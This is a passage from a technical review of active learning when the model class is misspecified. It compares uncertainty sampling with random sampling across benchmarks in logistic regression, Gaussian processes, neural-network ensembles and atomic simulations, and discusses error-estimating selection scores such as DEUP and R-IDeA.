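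This benchmark provides limited evidence about random sampling. A ratio to iGS does not show how random sampling compared with uncertainty sampling. The error measure also covers the whole pool and counts every labelled example as predicted perfectly, so a rule gains by labelling an example that the model would get wrong, even if the label improves no other prediction. The test error used for the polynomials does not reward this.

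### Logistic regression on real data

Classification experiments help show how far these findings extend, but they usually use a different selection score. Uncertainty sampling commonly selects the input whose predicted class probabilities are closest to even. How close they are to even measures total predictive uncertainty, which includes label noise as well as model variance.

Yang and Loog (2016) tested nine active learning methods on 44 real data sets in *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression*, the classic comparison for a simple classifier. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, so its boundary between two classes is a straight line or a plane. They ran each experiment 20 times, starting with one labelled example per class, and scored each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against the number of labels.

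The table counts the data sets on which each method was significantly better than random sampling, significantly worse, or not significantly different. The two variance-reduction methods are related to the averaging rule for regression.

| Method | Better | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 33 | 7 | 4 |
| Expected error reduction | 32 | 3 | 9 |
| Expected variance reduction | 32 | 3 | 9 |
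| Fisher information variance reduction | 29 | 3 | 12 |
| Maximum error reduction | 20 | 5 | 19 |

Uncertainty sampling, the simplest of the nine methods, had the best record. But every method did significantly worse than random sampling on some data sets, even after averaging over repeated runs. On a data set called blood, random sampling beat all nine.

Uncertainty sampling lost to random sampling mostly on data sets where logistic regression predicted poorly. Yang and Loog ranked the data sets by difficulty, using the score that random sampling achieved. Uncertainty sampling had a lower average score than random sampling on 5 of the 17 hardest data sets, 1 of the 17 of medium difficulty and none of the 10 easiest. A straight boundary that fits badly would produce this pattern, but so would overlapping classes, because then even the best possible classifier makes many mistakes. Accuracy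 alone is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

One of their simulations shows a failure with another cause. The data form two large clusters in the middle and smaller clusters to the sides. If the first two labels come from the middle clusters, the learner can start with a completely wrong boundary. Most of the methods then kept labelling points near that boundary and never found the smaller clusters. Random sampling found them by chance and did far better than every method except one, which also favoured points far from those already labelled. The immediate cause of the failure is an early estimate based on two labels, which the selection rule keeps from being corrected.

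Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* that earlier benchmarks on tabular data disagree about whether uncertainty sampling is still competitive. Their larger comparison supports the view that it is.

### A simulation with corrupted labels

In *Optimal Sample Selection Through Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Deep Learning*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) directly controlled how misspecified a logistic model was. Their data contain only three distinct inputs, $(1,0)$, $(0.1,0.1)$ and $(0,1)$. The first appears 1,000 times and the other two 100,000 times each. The true probability of a positive label at the first input is 0.88, but they generated its training labels with a probability of 0.73 in one version and 0.27 in another.

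Each method chose 1,000 of the 201,000 examples. Random sampling includes about five copies of the rare input. The method of Lin and colleagues is more likely to choose examples with higher uncertainty, so it picks the rare input much more often. It performed well when the labels were uncorrupted, but got worse quickly as the corruption increased, and at the strongest level it did worse than random sampling.

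Unlike the polynomial experiments, this simulation draws inputs at random instead of always taking the most uncertain one, and it reweights the chosen examples to compensate. It also corrupts only the training labels and tests against the original probabilities, so even a model that could represent the corrupted labels exactly would be wrong at test time. The result shows that uncertainty can direct labels to the inputs where the data are least reliable, but corrupted training labels are a harsher problem than a true function outside the model class.

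### Clean labels, noisy labels and the choice of metric

In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) tested uncertainty sampling with logistic regression on three data sets: breast cancer diagnoses, banknote authentication and MAGIC, which separates gamma-ray signals from background events in telescope data. Each of the 100 runs per data set started with 20 labels and added five at a time up to 120. The score was balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, averaged over all label budgets.

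With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.77 percentage points on breast cancer, 1.45 on banknotes and 1.09 on MAGIC, all statistically significant gains. Uy continued the breast cancer experiment to 400 labels. The advantage peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and then narrowed, as in the polynomial experiments, but was still 0.27 points at the end.

Uy also flipped some of the training labels, up to an average of 30%. In one condition, every label was equally likely to be wrong, and in another, errors were more likely on hard examples, which uncertainty sampling prefers. On breast cancer, the second condition reduced uncertainty sampling's advantage over random sampling by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than the first at six of the eight noise levels. On the other two data sets, the two conditions did not differ significantly. The average advantage over the full range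 of budgets did not fall below zero in any condition.

On the clean MAGIC data, the effect of uncertainty sampling depended on the measure of error. With 120 labels, it improved balanced accuracy by 1.12 points but lowered average precision, which measures how well the predicted probabilities rank true signals above background events, by 2.21 points. The share of signals detected also fell, by 3.20 points when the classifier could accept at most 1% of the background and by 9.23 points when it could accept at most 10%. These limits matter to the telescope's users because mistaking background for a signal is worse for them than missing a signal. A possible reason for the mixed results is that labels near the boundary help to place it, which improves balanced accuracy, but help less with ranking the examples far from it.

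## Gaussian processes, ensembles and neural networks

A straight line cannot fit a curved function, so one remedy is a model that can fit almost anything. In experiments by Rahmati and colleagues, uncertainty sampling helped a Gaussian process with a flexible kernel on targets where it hurt one with a linear kernel. But a flexible model still needs assumptions to predict between its labelled examples, and its variance depends on those assumptions. If they are wrong, uncertainty sampling can choose poor inputs to label, even though the model could represent the true function.

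### A wrong length scale

The radial basis function kernel gives the outputs at two inputs a distance $d$ apart the covariance

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

if the function's values have prior variance 1. The *length scale* $\ell$ sets how quickly the function varies. Whatever its value, a Gaussian process with this kernel can come as close as we like to any continuous function on a bounded region. A wrong length scale therefore acts like a wrong prior, and enough labels in every part of the region repair it. The trouble comes earlier, while labels are few.

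Suppose the concrete laboratory adds a second input, the grain size of the sand, and puts both inputs on a common scale. Strength varies quickly with the water ratio (length scale 0.5) and slowly with grain size (length scale 4), but the learner assumes a length scale of 1 for both. The laboratory has tested one recipe, with negligible noise. Recipe A differs from it by 0.5 in water ratio, and recipe B by 1 in grain size. For each new recipe, the learner predicts $w$ times the tested value, where $w$ is the covariance it assumes between the tested recipe and the new one. If the true covariance is $c$, the expected squared error is $1 - 2wc + w^2$.

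| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Model variance with the assumed length scales | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Expected squared error | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Model variance with the correct length scales | 0.63 | 0.06 |

Uncertainty sampling tests B, where the error is about a quarter as large as at A. The learner would also keep spacing its tests equally in both directions, which wastes many of them on grain size.

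Practitioners usually choose the length scale and the noise variance by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the observed labels under the model. The predictive variance then depends on the labels only through these fitted values. Each input dimension has one length scale for the whole region, so a stretch where the function changes quickly gets no more predictive variance than a flat stretch with equally dense labels.

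### Averaging over length scales and noise levels

With few labels, very different hyperparameter settings can explain the data equally well. A long length scale with high noise gives a smooth curve with points scattered around it, while a short length scale with low noise gives a wiggly curve that passes close to every point. Maximising the likelihood selects only one of these settings.

In *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes* (2022), Riis, Antunes and colleagues proposed using both explanations to choose queries. A fully Bayesian Gaussian process puts a prior on the length scale and noise variance and draws many settings from their posterior. One of their two selection scores is the variance of the mean predictions across those settings. The other adds the average of the predictive variances from each setting.

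Ignoring noise, suppose two settings are equally probable. At input P, both predict 3 with variance 1. At input Q, the smooth curve predicts 0 with variance 0.2, and the wiggly curve predicts 2 with variance 0.6. Using either setting alone, the learner would choose P. Across the two settings, the disagreement is 0 at P and 1 at Q, and the combined score is 1 at P and 1.4 at Q, so under either new score the learner would choose Q, where a label would show which curve is right.

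The disagreement depends on the labels because the mean predictions do. If the measured strengths lay on a gentle curve, the two explanations would give nearly the same predictions and the disagreement would shrink. The predictive variance of a model with fixed settings does not change with the labels in this way.

Riis and colleagues tested the scores on six simulated functions with one to six inputs, starting from three labels and repeating each run ten times. They measured the area under the curve of test error against the number of labels. Compared with selecting by the variance of a Gaussian process, the disagreement score reduced this area by 9% on average and the combined score by 12%. The disagreement score did worse than variance on two of the six functions. A third rule, which selects points only to learn the length scale and noise, increased the area by 49%, so learning these settings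 well does not guarantee accurate predictions.

Two of the functions are wiggly in one part of the input region and almost straight in another, so no single length scale suits them. The combined score still reduced the area by 10% and 9% on these functions. Averaging over settings can thus reduce the harm from a wrong kernel, although every setting assumes one length scale for the whole region. The experiments compared the new scores with variance, not with random sampling. On how querying by disagreement compares with random querying, Riis and colleagues cite Burbidge, Rowland and King, who found that it gains more over random querying when labels are less noisy, and may do worse than random querying when the model is misspecified.

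### Disagreement in an ensemble

Neural networks rarely come with a usable posterior, so practitioners often train several and use the variance of their predictions. An active learner that queries where this variance is largest follows a rule called *query by committee*. If $M$ networks predict $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_M$ at an input and their average is $\bar y$, then

$$\frac1M\sum_{m}(\hat y_m - f)^2 = (\bar y - f)^2 + \frac1M\sum_{m}(\hat y_m-\bar y)^2 .$$

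The left side is the average squared error of the members. The middle term is the squared error of the ensemble's own prediction. The last term is the members' disagreement, which does not include the ensemble's error.

Suppose five networks predict strengths of 23, 24, 24, 24 and 25 for a mix whose true strength is 27. The variance of their predictions is 0.4, the squared error of their average is 9, and the average squared error of the members is 9.4. Adding more networks of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the variance but leave the squared error of the average at about 9.

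Members of an ensemble usually differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. If the architecture leaves out atoms beyond a certain distance, every member misses the forces from those atoms. A penalty on large weights flattens the same sharp peak in every member, and all members extrapolate in similar ways across a gap in the training data. Training members on different subsets of the data or mixing architectures lets the ensemble's variance capture more of the error, but only the part that differs between members.

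Ensemble size also matters. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026), a review of more than seventy studies, reports that a typical committee in atomic simulation has three to eight models. A variance estimated from five normally distributed predictions has a standard error of about 70% of its value, so chance alone can change how the candidates are ranked.

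*Training-Free Neural Active Learning with Initialization-Robustness Guarantees* (Hemachandra, Dai and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known result about infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. Across random starting weights, their predictions at a new input are normally distributed, and the labels affect the mean of that distribution but not its variance. The disagreement within an ensemble of such networks therefore does not depend on the labels, as with the predictive variance of the straight line with fixed noise. In networks of ordinary width, training also changes the internal features, so the labels can affect the disagreement.

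Hemachandra and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the error of such a network at any input is at most a constant times the standard deviation of a related Gaussian process. The proof assumes that the true function lies in the function space of that process's kernel and has a bounded norm there. Every function in that space is continuous, so a function with a sudden step lies outside it. This assumption has the same role as the assumption of a correct model class for polynomials.

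The guarantee also gives only an upper bound on the error, so an input with a larger standard deviation can have a smaller error. For example, if the constant is 5 and the standard deviations at two inputs are 0.1 and 0.2, the errors can be at most 0.5 and 1, but they could be 0.4 and 0.1. Hemachandra and colleagues use a selection rule that chooses which inputs to label before any network has been trained. It aims to reduce the variance over the whole test set and does not rely on ranking single inputs by standard deviation. It outperformed the methods they compared it with.

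### Measured correlations between spread and error

In practice, an ensemble's spread can be only loosely related to its error. Ribes, Dunlop and Mercado (2026), in *TACK*, assembled data on 3,514 molecules that make a cell destroy a chosen protein. They tested ensembles on molecules unlike those in training, predicting potency (how little of the molecule is enough) and maximum degradation (the largest share of the protein it removes). For each quantity, they compared the average of all 500 trained models with the average of the 25 best.

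| Quantity and ensemble | Rank correlation of spread with absolute error | Errors within one standard deviation | Errors within two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potency, 500 models | 0.355 | 42.4% | 78.3% |
| Potency, 25 models | 0.303 | 33.6% | 64.5% |
| Maximum degradation, 500 models | 0.694 | 37.3% | 80.5% |
| Maximum degradation, 25 models | 0.614 | 21.3% | 49.7% |

If the errors were normal and the predicted standard deviations correct, the last two columns would be 68% and 95%. The ensemble with the worst coverage, 21.3%, ranked the errors far better than either potency ensemble. Its standard deviations would make poor error bars but might be good for choosing queries.

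Even correct uncertainties can have a rank correlation near 0.3 with the errors when the uncertainties vary little between inputs, so 0.355 does not by itself show a bad ranking. The high correlation for maximum degradation may be partly due to the scale, which stops at 100%. Most molecules score near that limit, where both spread and error have little room to grow. The coverage figures compare noisy laboratory measurements with the spread of the models, which does not include measurement noise, so some of the shortfall comes from that noise rather than from error that the members share. Ribes and colleagues suspect the noise is substantial because the measurements come from many laboratories and protocols.

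Ranking inputs by predictive variance can be very useful when labels have no noise and the test inputs resemble the pool. In *Active learning for photonic crystals*, Lopez, Loh and colleagues (2026) used labels from simulations to train a network to predict the size of a patterned material's largest photonic band gap, a range of light frequencies that the material blocks. They treated the weights of the network's last layer as random and used the resulting variance to choose which inputs to label. The rank correlation between this variance and squared error stayed positive at every stage of the experiment.

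Starting from 50 labels and adding 50 at a time, the network needed 935 labels on average to match the accuracy that random sampling reached with 2,500. An ensemble of ten networks did about as well but took about ten times as much training. The last-layer variance looks like the variance of a linear model, but it is computed from features learned from the labels. It can therefore adapt to the labels, unlike the variance of a straight-line model with fixed noise.

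### Calibrating on familiar materials

If an ensemble's spread is too small, one can rescale it to match the errors on held-out data. Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, tested whether such calibration improves data selection. They removed every compound containing fluorine from a database of computed properties of crystalline materials, and in a separate version removed every compound containing iron. They trained on most of the roughly 70,000 remaining materials and kept a fifth of them as a test set of familiar materials.

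They chose fluorine because earlier work had shown that their graph network, ALIGNN, fails on fluorine when trained without it, and iron because ALIGNN still performs adequately when trained without iron. The table shows the average absolute error of a single network, in electronvolts per atom for formation energy and electronvolts for band gap.

| Property and missing element | Familiar test materials | Materials with the missing element |
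|---|---|---|
| Formation energy, fluorine | 0.036 | 1.091 |
| Formation energy, iron | 0.037 | 0.064 |
| Band gap, fluorine | 0.137 | 1.244 |
| Band gap, iron | 0.155 | 0.171 |

The researchers estimated the graph networks' uncertainty in two ways. The first was the standard deviation across five networks with different random starts. The second needed only one trained network. They shifted its weights along two directions, kept the versions whose loss stayed low, fitted a normal distribution to each weight and sampled new networks from these distributions. For the tree-based models, they used the disagreement between one random forest and one boosted-tree model.

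They then calibrated the graph networks' uncertainties in two ways, both fitted to the errors on the familiar test set. A linear adjustment replaced each standard deviation $s$ with $as+b$. A small neural network took the prediction and its standard deviation and returned a corrected standard deviation. For formation energy, the small network removed nearly all the miscalibration on familiar materials, but the linear adjustment worked slightly better on the compounds with the missing element.

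For active learning, a random fifth of the compounds with the missing element (1,087 for fluorine, 817 for iron) became the test set and the rest became the pool. Each method added between 5% and 100% of the pool to the original training data, and the researchers ran every experiment with five random seeds. For the formation energy of fluorine compounds, random sampling matched or beat every uncertainty score until a fifth of the pool was labeled, and the single network's scores did not beat it until about half was labeled. For iron, the five-network ensemble stayed ahead of random sampling, but by less than the variation between seeds. For the band gap of fluorine compounds, no score beat random sampling, with or without calibration.

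The linear adjustment could hardly have helped, because when $a$ is positive, $as+b$ ranks the candidates in the same order as $s$ and the learner makes the same queries. The small neural network can change the order because it also takes the prediction into account. Dale and colleagues found that calibration sometimes made selection worse, and they suggest that it moved the most uncertain compounds down the ranking in favour of more typical ones.

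Calibration on familiar data estimates how large the errors are for a given spread, so it works only where that relation still holds. The average error on fluorine compounds was 30 times the error on familiar materials, so the spread would also have had to grow about thirtyfold. It did not grow that much. The five networks had reached similar losses and agreed so closely that most of their error bars did not reach the true values. A calibrator cannot correct this, because it gives two compounds with the same prediction and the same spread the same corrected value, even if the networks share a large error on one of them and none on the other.

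The study's title suggests poor uncertainty as a possible cause of the failures, but the experiments do not confirm it. A direct test would need a score that reliably tracks error on fluorine compounds, and none of the scores tried did. The choice of test compounds may also have contributed. They were a random part of the group that supplied the pool, so random queries matched the test distribution, and favoring extreme compounds lost that advantage.

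### Noise mistaken for model variance

A learner can also choose badly when its predictive variance is accurate, if that variance is mostly noise. Suppose the model variance $v$ is 3 and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 1 at input A, while at input B they are 0.5 and 5. The total is 4 at A and 5.5 at B, so uncertainty sampling queries B. One label lowers the model variance by $v^2/(v+\sigma^2)$, which is 2.25 at A and about 0.05 at B. The total at B never falls below 5, which is more than the total at A, so the learner would keep querying B.

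Subtracting the noise requires knowing how much of the total variance it makes up. Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Decoupled PFNs*, show that the predictions alone are not enough to determine this. They study *prior-fitted networks*, which train on many synthetic data sets and then predict on a new one from its labelled examples, with no further training. Such a network learns to predict noisy labels. If it predicts a normal distribution with variance 4, the model variance could be 3.9 and the noise variance 0.1, or the other way round.

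Their solution is to train the network on the noise-free value and the noise variance at every input. Both are available because researchers write the program that generates the synthetic data. One output gives a distribution for the noise-free value, and the variance of that distribution is the selection score. Another output gives the noise variance.

The researchers tested the method on five real regression data sets, starting with 1,024 labels and adding 1,024 more, one at a time, from a pool of 5,000. They built it on two existing networks and compared each with a version that selects points by total variance. Selecting by model variance gave a lower root mean squared error in 7 of 10 comparisons, but the gains were about 1% at most. The two versions also differ in training, so some of the gain could come from better predictions rather than better selection. The main comparison does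 not include random sampling.

The split can fail when the assumptions behind it are wrong. Riis and colleagues tested their scores on simulated data from motorcycle accidents, where the noise varies strongly along the input, using a Gaussian process that assumes equal noise everywhere. Although the disagreement score contains no noise term, the noise led it to put too many queries in the middle of the range, where different settings explained the scatter differently. The combined score did well because its average variance pushed queries out to the rest of the range. For prior-fitted networks, the corresponding risk is that noise in real data behaves differently from noise in the synthetic data, which Bergna and colleagues list as an open question.

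### Water, ice and other atomic simulations

Chemists and physicists use neural networks to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on each atom. The labels come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are slow but almost free of noise, so other causes of failure are easier to see. Chepkasov and colleagues report that active learning often cuts the number of calculations tenfold for models of a single material. They also report that committee disagreement correlated only weakly and unreliably with true error in several recent comparisons, and that random sampling has sometimes done better than active learning.

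Some of the clearest reductions in labelling come from running a simulation and requesting a label only when the model starts to extrapolate. In a simulation of 128 lithium atoms at the melting point, Podryabinkin and Shapeev needed about 50 additional calculations to avoid any failure, while a scheme that added one every 100 steps used 1,500 and still failed. Their criterion, which resembles leverage, measures how far a new arrangement of atoms lies outside the span of the labelled ones. It suits the task because a single bad extrapolation can ruin a simulation, so the largest error matters more than the average.

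Liquid water at room temperature gave the opposite result. Stolte, Daru and colleagues (2024), in *Random sampling versus active learning algorithms for machine learning potentials*, drew training structures from a long simulation of 128 water molecules. One scheme picked structures at random, and another added the ten structures on which eight networks disagreed most at each step. They ran each scheme ten times and tested on 667 held-out structures. For the same number of labels, random sampling gave smaller test errors.

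The difference came from small, nearly constant offsets in the predicted energy, caused by the unusual structures that the committee preferred. A constant offset does not change the forces, so it hardly matters in a simulation, and it affects the squared error but not the correlation between predicted and true energies. All the models reproduced the structure of the liquid accurately, even with 200 training structures. Covariate shift raised the squared error here but had little effect on what the researchers wanted to compute.

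In another study of water, selecting data by uncertainty did much better than the alternatives. Bi, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Full-data accuracy with fewer labels*, started with a network trained on liquid water, selected from a pool of 1,140 arrangements from several forms of ice, and tested on both liquid and ice. They measured uncertainty with a committee and with a score that applies the leverage formula to the last-layer features of a single network. The table gives the average energy error in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. A network trained on all the data reached 1.3.

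| Selection score | 50 ice labels | 100 ice labels |
|---|---|---|
| Committee disagreement | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Last-layer variance of the energy | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Random sampling | 11.9 | above the uncertainty scores |

The gap was wider on the hardest cases. With 50 labels, the average error over the worst 1% of test arrangements was 104 for random sampling and 10 for the committee. Random sampling kept improving up to 200 labels but never quite matched the committee.

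The two water studies differ most in what the starting model already covered. Stolte and colleagues drew their pool from one temperature and density, so its structures were similar and a small random sample represented them well. The ice pool was deliberately unfamiliar to the starting network, which had enormous errors on parts of it. The learner found these errors using the scores, and more labels could remove them.

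Uncertainty did not help with the fluorine compounds, which were also unfamiliar, so an unfamiliar pool is not enough. One difference is that high scores did correspond to large errors for water. In a separate test on liquid water, the 5% of arrangements with the highest last-layer variance contained 7.6 times as many of the worst energy errors as a random 5%. The studies also differ in the type of network and in the number of labels added relative to the original training set, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of how well uncertainty tracks error.

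## Selecting by estimated error instead of variance

None of the uncertainty scores in the fluorine experiments tracked error reliably, so those experiments cannot show how much a reliable score would help. A small calculation can show this, using the straight-line learner again, with inputs between −1 and 1, a uniform test distribution, the true function $\beta x^2$ and no noise. Suppose the learner has a perfect score, which at every step is highest at the input where the learner's squared error is largest.

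Suppose the first two labels are at the ends. The fitted line is flat at height $\beta$, and its squared error is largest at the centre, where it is $\beta^2$. A label there lowers the line to $2\beta/3$. The squared error is still larger at the centre ($4\beta^2/9$) than at the ends ($\beta^2/9$), so the learner labels the centre again, and the line drops to $\beta/2$. Now the squared error is $\beta^2/4$ at the centre and at both ends. The learner keeps querying these three points, and the line settles at $\beta/2$.

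| Labels chosen by | Height of the line in the long run | Test error | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model variance | $\beta$ | $8\beta^2/15 \approx 0.533\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
| True squared error | $\beta/2$ | $7\beta^2/60 \approx 0.117\beta^2$ | $0.25\beta^2$ |
| Random sampling | $\beta/3$ | $4\beta^2/45 \approx 0.089\beta^2$ | $0.444\beta^2$ |

Selecting by the true error gives a much lower test error than selecting by variance, but it is still about 31% higher than that of random sampling. The errors are largest at the ends and the centre because the truth is curved, and the fitted line stays straight however many labels are added there. The extra labels only pull the line toward the values at those inputs and away from the height that suits the whole interval.

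The perfect score does minimise the largest squared error, bringing it down to $\beta^2/4$, the lowest any straight line can achieve. After four labels its test error is $0.117\beta^2$, compared with an average of about $0.2\beta^2$ for random sampling, which needs about a dozen labels to catch up.

Selecting by a score that tracks the error may therefore not beat random sampling, even when the score equals the error at every input. The result depends on how much the chosen labels lower the test error. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the learner has ten labels, placed symmetrically, with an average squared input of 0.4. The fitted line is flat at 0.4, its squared error is 0.36 at the ends and 0.16 at the centre, and the test error is 0.093. A label at one end, where the error is largest, would raise the test error to 0.105, while a label at the centre would lower it to 0.090.

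The rule that minimises average variance predicts how a label will affect error across the whole test distribution, but it covers only the variance part of that error. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) extends the rule to many other measures of loss, but it computes the expected loss from the model's own probabilities, so the score leaves out error caused by a wrong model class.

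### A second model as a stand-in for the truth

Rahmati and colleagues propose two scores for learners whose model class is too small. One trains a second model $g$ on the same labels as a stand-in for the unknown truth, and scores each candidate by $(g(x) - \hat y(x))^2$, the squared difference between its prediction and the learner's. In their test, $g$ is a Gaussian process, the learner fits a straight line, and the truth is the quadratic plus cosine from their opening example. Starting from one random label, the learner did better with this score than with random sampling.

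The other score is an upper bound on the error. Selection only requires ranking the candidate points, so a bound that rises and falls with the error would be enough. The bound comes from earlier work that models the true function as a Gaussian process, and the user has to supply limits on how steep that function can be and how much it can vary. On the same target, this score also beat random sampling. According to the paper, its success depends on how closely the bound follows the pattern of the error.

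Each result comes from a single target, unlike the 100 random cubics in the main experiment. The results are consistent with the perfect-score calculation, because a score that tracks the error can do better at first even if it does worse in the long run. The size of the eventual loss depends on the shape of the true function. If the inputs run from −2 to 2 and the quadratic coefficient is 1, a perfect score ends with a test error about 30% above that of the best line. With a coefficient of 0.1, the gap is only about 1%. The cosine goes as far above the line as below it, so the line that minimizes the largest error also nearly minimizes the average error.

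Another difficulty with an estimated error score is that the Gaussian process must learn the true function well enough to show where the line is wrong, from only the labels collected to fit the line. If it succeeds, the laboratory could predict with the Gaussian process and drop the line. The method makes most sense when the laboratory needs the simple model for another reason, such as a formula that engineers can apply by hand.

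### Learners that can remove the errors they find

Labelling the input with the largest error works better when a label removes the error at its own input. Suppose the laboratory sells many unrelated products, the model has a separate parameter for each, and there is no noise. Testing a product once then removes its error and changes no other prediction, so the test error falls by the product's squared error times its share of the orders. The product with the largest error is the right choice if all products sell equally, but it can be the wrong one otherwise. For example, a product with a squared error of 9 and 1% of orders contributes 0.09 to the test error, while one with a squared error of 4 and 10% of orders contributes 0.4.

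Neural networks are closer to this case than straight lines are. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) found that the covariate shift from active learning can hurt models with few parameters, such as linear regression, but can help neural networks, where each label mostly changes predictions for nearby inputs.

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in *DEUP* (Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction), where they argue for error as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. They define epistemic uncertainty at an input as the expected loss there minus that of the best possible predictor. For squared error, this is exactly $(\hat y(x) - f(x))^2$, so it includes error from a wrong model class. They say that accounting for this bias is particularly useful when the learner's *effective capacity*, the range of functions its training procedure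 can reach, depends on the data. For example, a network trained with early stopping may reach a better function when it gets labels in a region where its error is high, whereas a straight-line model has the same two parameters whatever the labels are.

DEUP trains a second model to predict the learner's loss and subtracts an estimate of the noise. If the laboratory can repeat a measurement, it can estimate the noise from the spread of the repeats. Suppose the learner predicts 20 for a mix, and two specimens break at 24 and 28. The average squared error is 40, the sample variance of the two strengths is 8, and the estimated squared error against the true strength is 32. If there are no repeats, Lahlou and colleagues do not subtract the noise. This overstates the uncertainty but hardly affects the ranking of candidates if the noise is similar everywhere.

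The error predictor needs errors on examples that the learner has not trained on. Active learning provides these without extra labels, because the current model's error on each newly labeled example can be measured before the example joins the training set. But the learner then retrains, and a large error at that input usually becomes much smaller. A predictor trained only on inputs and their old errors would keep directing queries to regions where the learner has already improved.

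Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor features that change as the data set grows, because the input alone was not enough in their tests. These features are the density of labelled inputs near $x$, the model variance at $x$, and whether $x$ already has a label. To get the predictor's first training data, they split the initial labelled points into parts, train the model on all but one, and record its errors on the part left out.

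If model variance were the only feature and the predicted error rose with it, DEUP would rank the candidates as uncertainty sampling does, so any improvement in the ranking has to come from the other features. The main experiments test DEUP on finding the input with the highest output, on exploration in reinforcement learning, and on the quality of its uncertainty estimates for images and drug combinations. They do not test whether DEUP reaches a lower test error than random sampling with the same number of labels. For a straight line fitted to a parabola, DEUP could at best match the perfect score.

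Cohn had already built a selection rule that estimates the learner's squared bias and chooses queries to minimise it. The learner uses *locally weighted regression*, which fits a separate regression for each prediction and gives nearby examples the most weight. A new label therefore mainly changes the predictions around it, and the bias can shrink as labels accumulate. On two simple kinematics problems, minimising bias outperformed minimising variance, even with noisy labels.

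When the learner is deterministic and the labels have no noise, all of the error is bias. Cohn observed that choosing queries to reduce variance still tends to work well for learners with no variance. This may be because the variance formula favours inputs far from the labelled ones, where a local learner is likely to be wrong for lack of data. Cohn and colleagues planned to combine bias and variance into a criterion that minimises the learner's expected error, and the calculation with ten labels supports using such a criterion.

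### Separating the error that labels can remove

Tang and colleagues split the test error into a part that the choice of labels can change and a part that it cannot. Writing $\bar f$ for the best-in-class function and averaging over the test distribution,

$$R(\hat y) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f)(\hat y - \bar f)\big].$$

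The misspecification term $\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f)^2]$ is fixed once the model class and the test distribution are fixed. The estimation term $\mathbb{E}[(\hat y - \bar f)^2]$ measures how far the fitted function is from the best function in the model class. The cross-term is positive when the two errors tend to have the same sign and negative when they tend to have opposite signs.

For linear regression the cross-term is zero, because if $\bar f - f$ were correlated with any line over the test distribution, adding a small multiple of that line to $\bar f$ would reduce its error, and $\bar f$ would not be the best line. In the perfect-score example, the misspecification term is $4\beta^2/45$ and the estimation term is $(\beta/2 - \beta/3)^2 = \beta^2/36$, which sum to $7\beta^2/60$. The perfect score follows the sum of the two errors at each input, but labels can reduce only the estimation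 error.

For nonlinear models, the cross-term can be negative and cancel some or all of the estimation term. The test error still cannot fall below that of $\bar f$, because no function in the class has a lower test error.

Tang and colleagues use the decomposition to sharpen the bound of Amortila and colleagues. The new bound still multiplies the misfit by the density ratio, but it is smaller if the product $(\hat y - \bar f)(\bar f - f)$ is positive on average over the labelled inputs. Where the product is positive, $\bar f$ lies between the truth and the fitted function, so a label pulls the fit toward both the truth and $\bar f$. Tang and colleagues call these inputs *de-amplifying*. This advantage is limited to small samples. With unlimited labels, least squares fits the labelled inputs at least as well as $\bar f$ does, so the average product cannot be positive.

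### The R-I and R-IDeA scores

Tang and colleagues build two scores from this analysis. R-I, for "representative and informative", starts from the expected information gain (EIG), which measures how much a label should reveal about the parameters. For a linear model with constant noise, it ranks inputs by model variance. R-I multiplies the gain by a factor that rewards inputs which make the labelled set look more like the test distribution:

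$$\text{R-I}(x) = \text{EIG}(x)\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{\text{MMD}(L \cup \{x\})}{\text{MMD}(L)}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the set of labelled inputs, and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two sets of inputs, in this case $L$ and a sample from the test distribution. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much representativeness counts. Suppose one candidate would cut the discrepancy by 20% and another would leave it unchanged. With $\lambda = 1$, their information gains are multiplied by 0.2 and 0, so R-I rules out the second candidate. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the factors are 0.8 and 0.75, and R-I prefers the second candidate if its information gain is 7% higher.

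R-IDeA adds a factor for de-amplification. Since the best-in-class function $\bar f$ is unknown, the learner approximates it with a second model $g$, trained to fit the labels while staying at least a distance $\tau$ from the current fit. The factor increases with the gap between $\hat y(x)$ and $g(x)$, which estimates the part of the error that labels can reduce. Rahmati and colleagues also use a second model in their score, but theirs approximates the truth, so their score estimates the whole error.

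In their theory for this factor, Tang and colleagues state that every input where $\hat y$ and $\bar f$ are far enough apart is de-amplifying, but the size of the gap does not determine the sign of the product. If $\bar f$ is 1 above the truth and $\hat y$ is 10 below $\bar f$, the product is −10 despite the large gap. The factor is better understood as a preference for inputs where the current fit disagrees with another plausible fit.

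### Results on polynomials, signal sources and drug concentrations

The polynomial experiment fits a straight line to $1 + 2x - 0.5x^2$ plus a little noise, with test inputs uniform between −4 and 4. Each of 20 runs collects ten labels. Choosing by information gain alone did worse than random sampling, R-I did better than both, and R-IDeA did best. A version of R-IDeA with the true $\bar f$ in place of the stand-in performed about the same. When the learner instead fitted a quadratic, which can represent the true function, all methods ended with similar errors.

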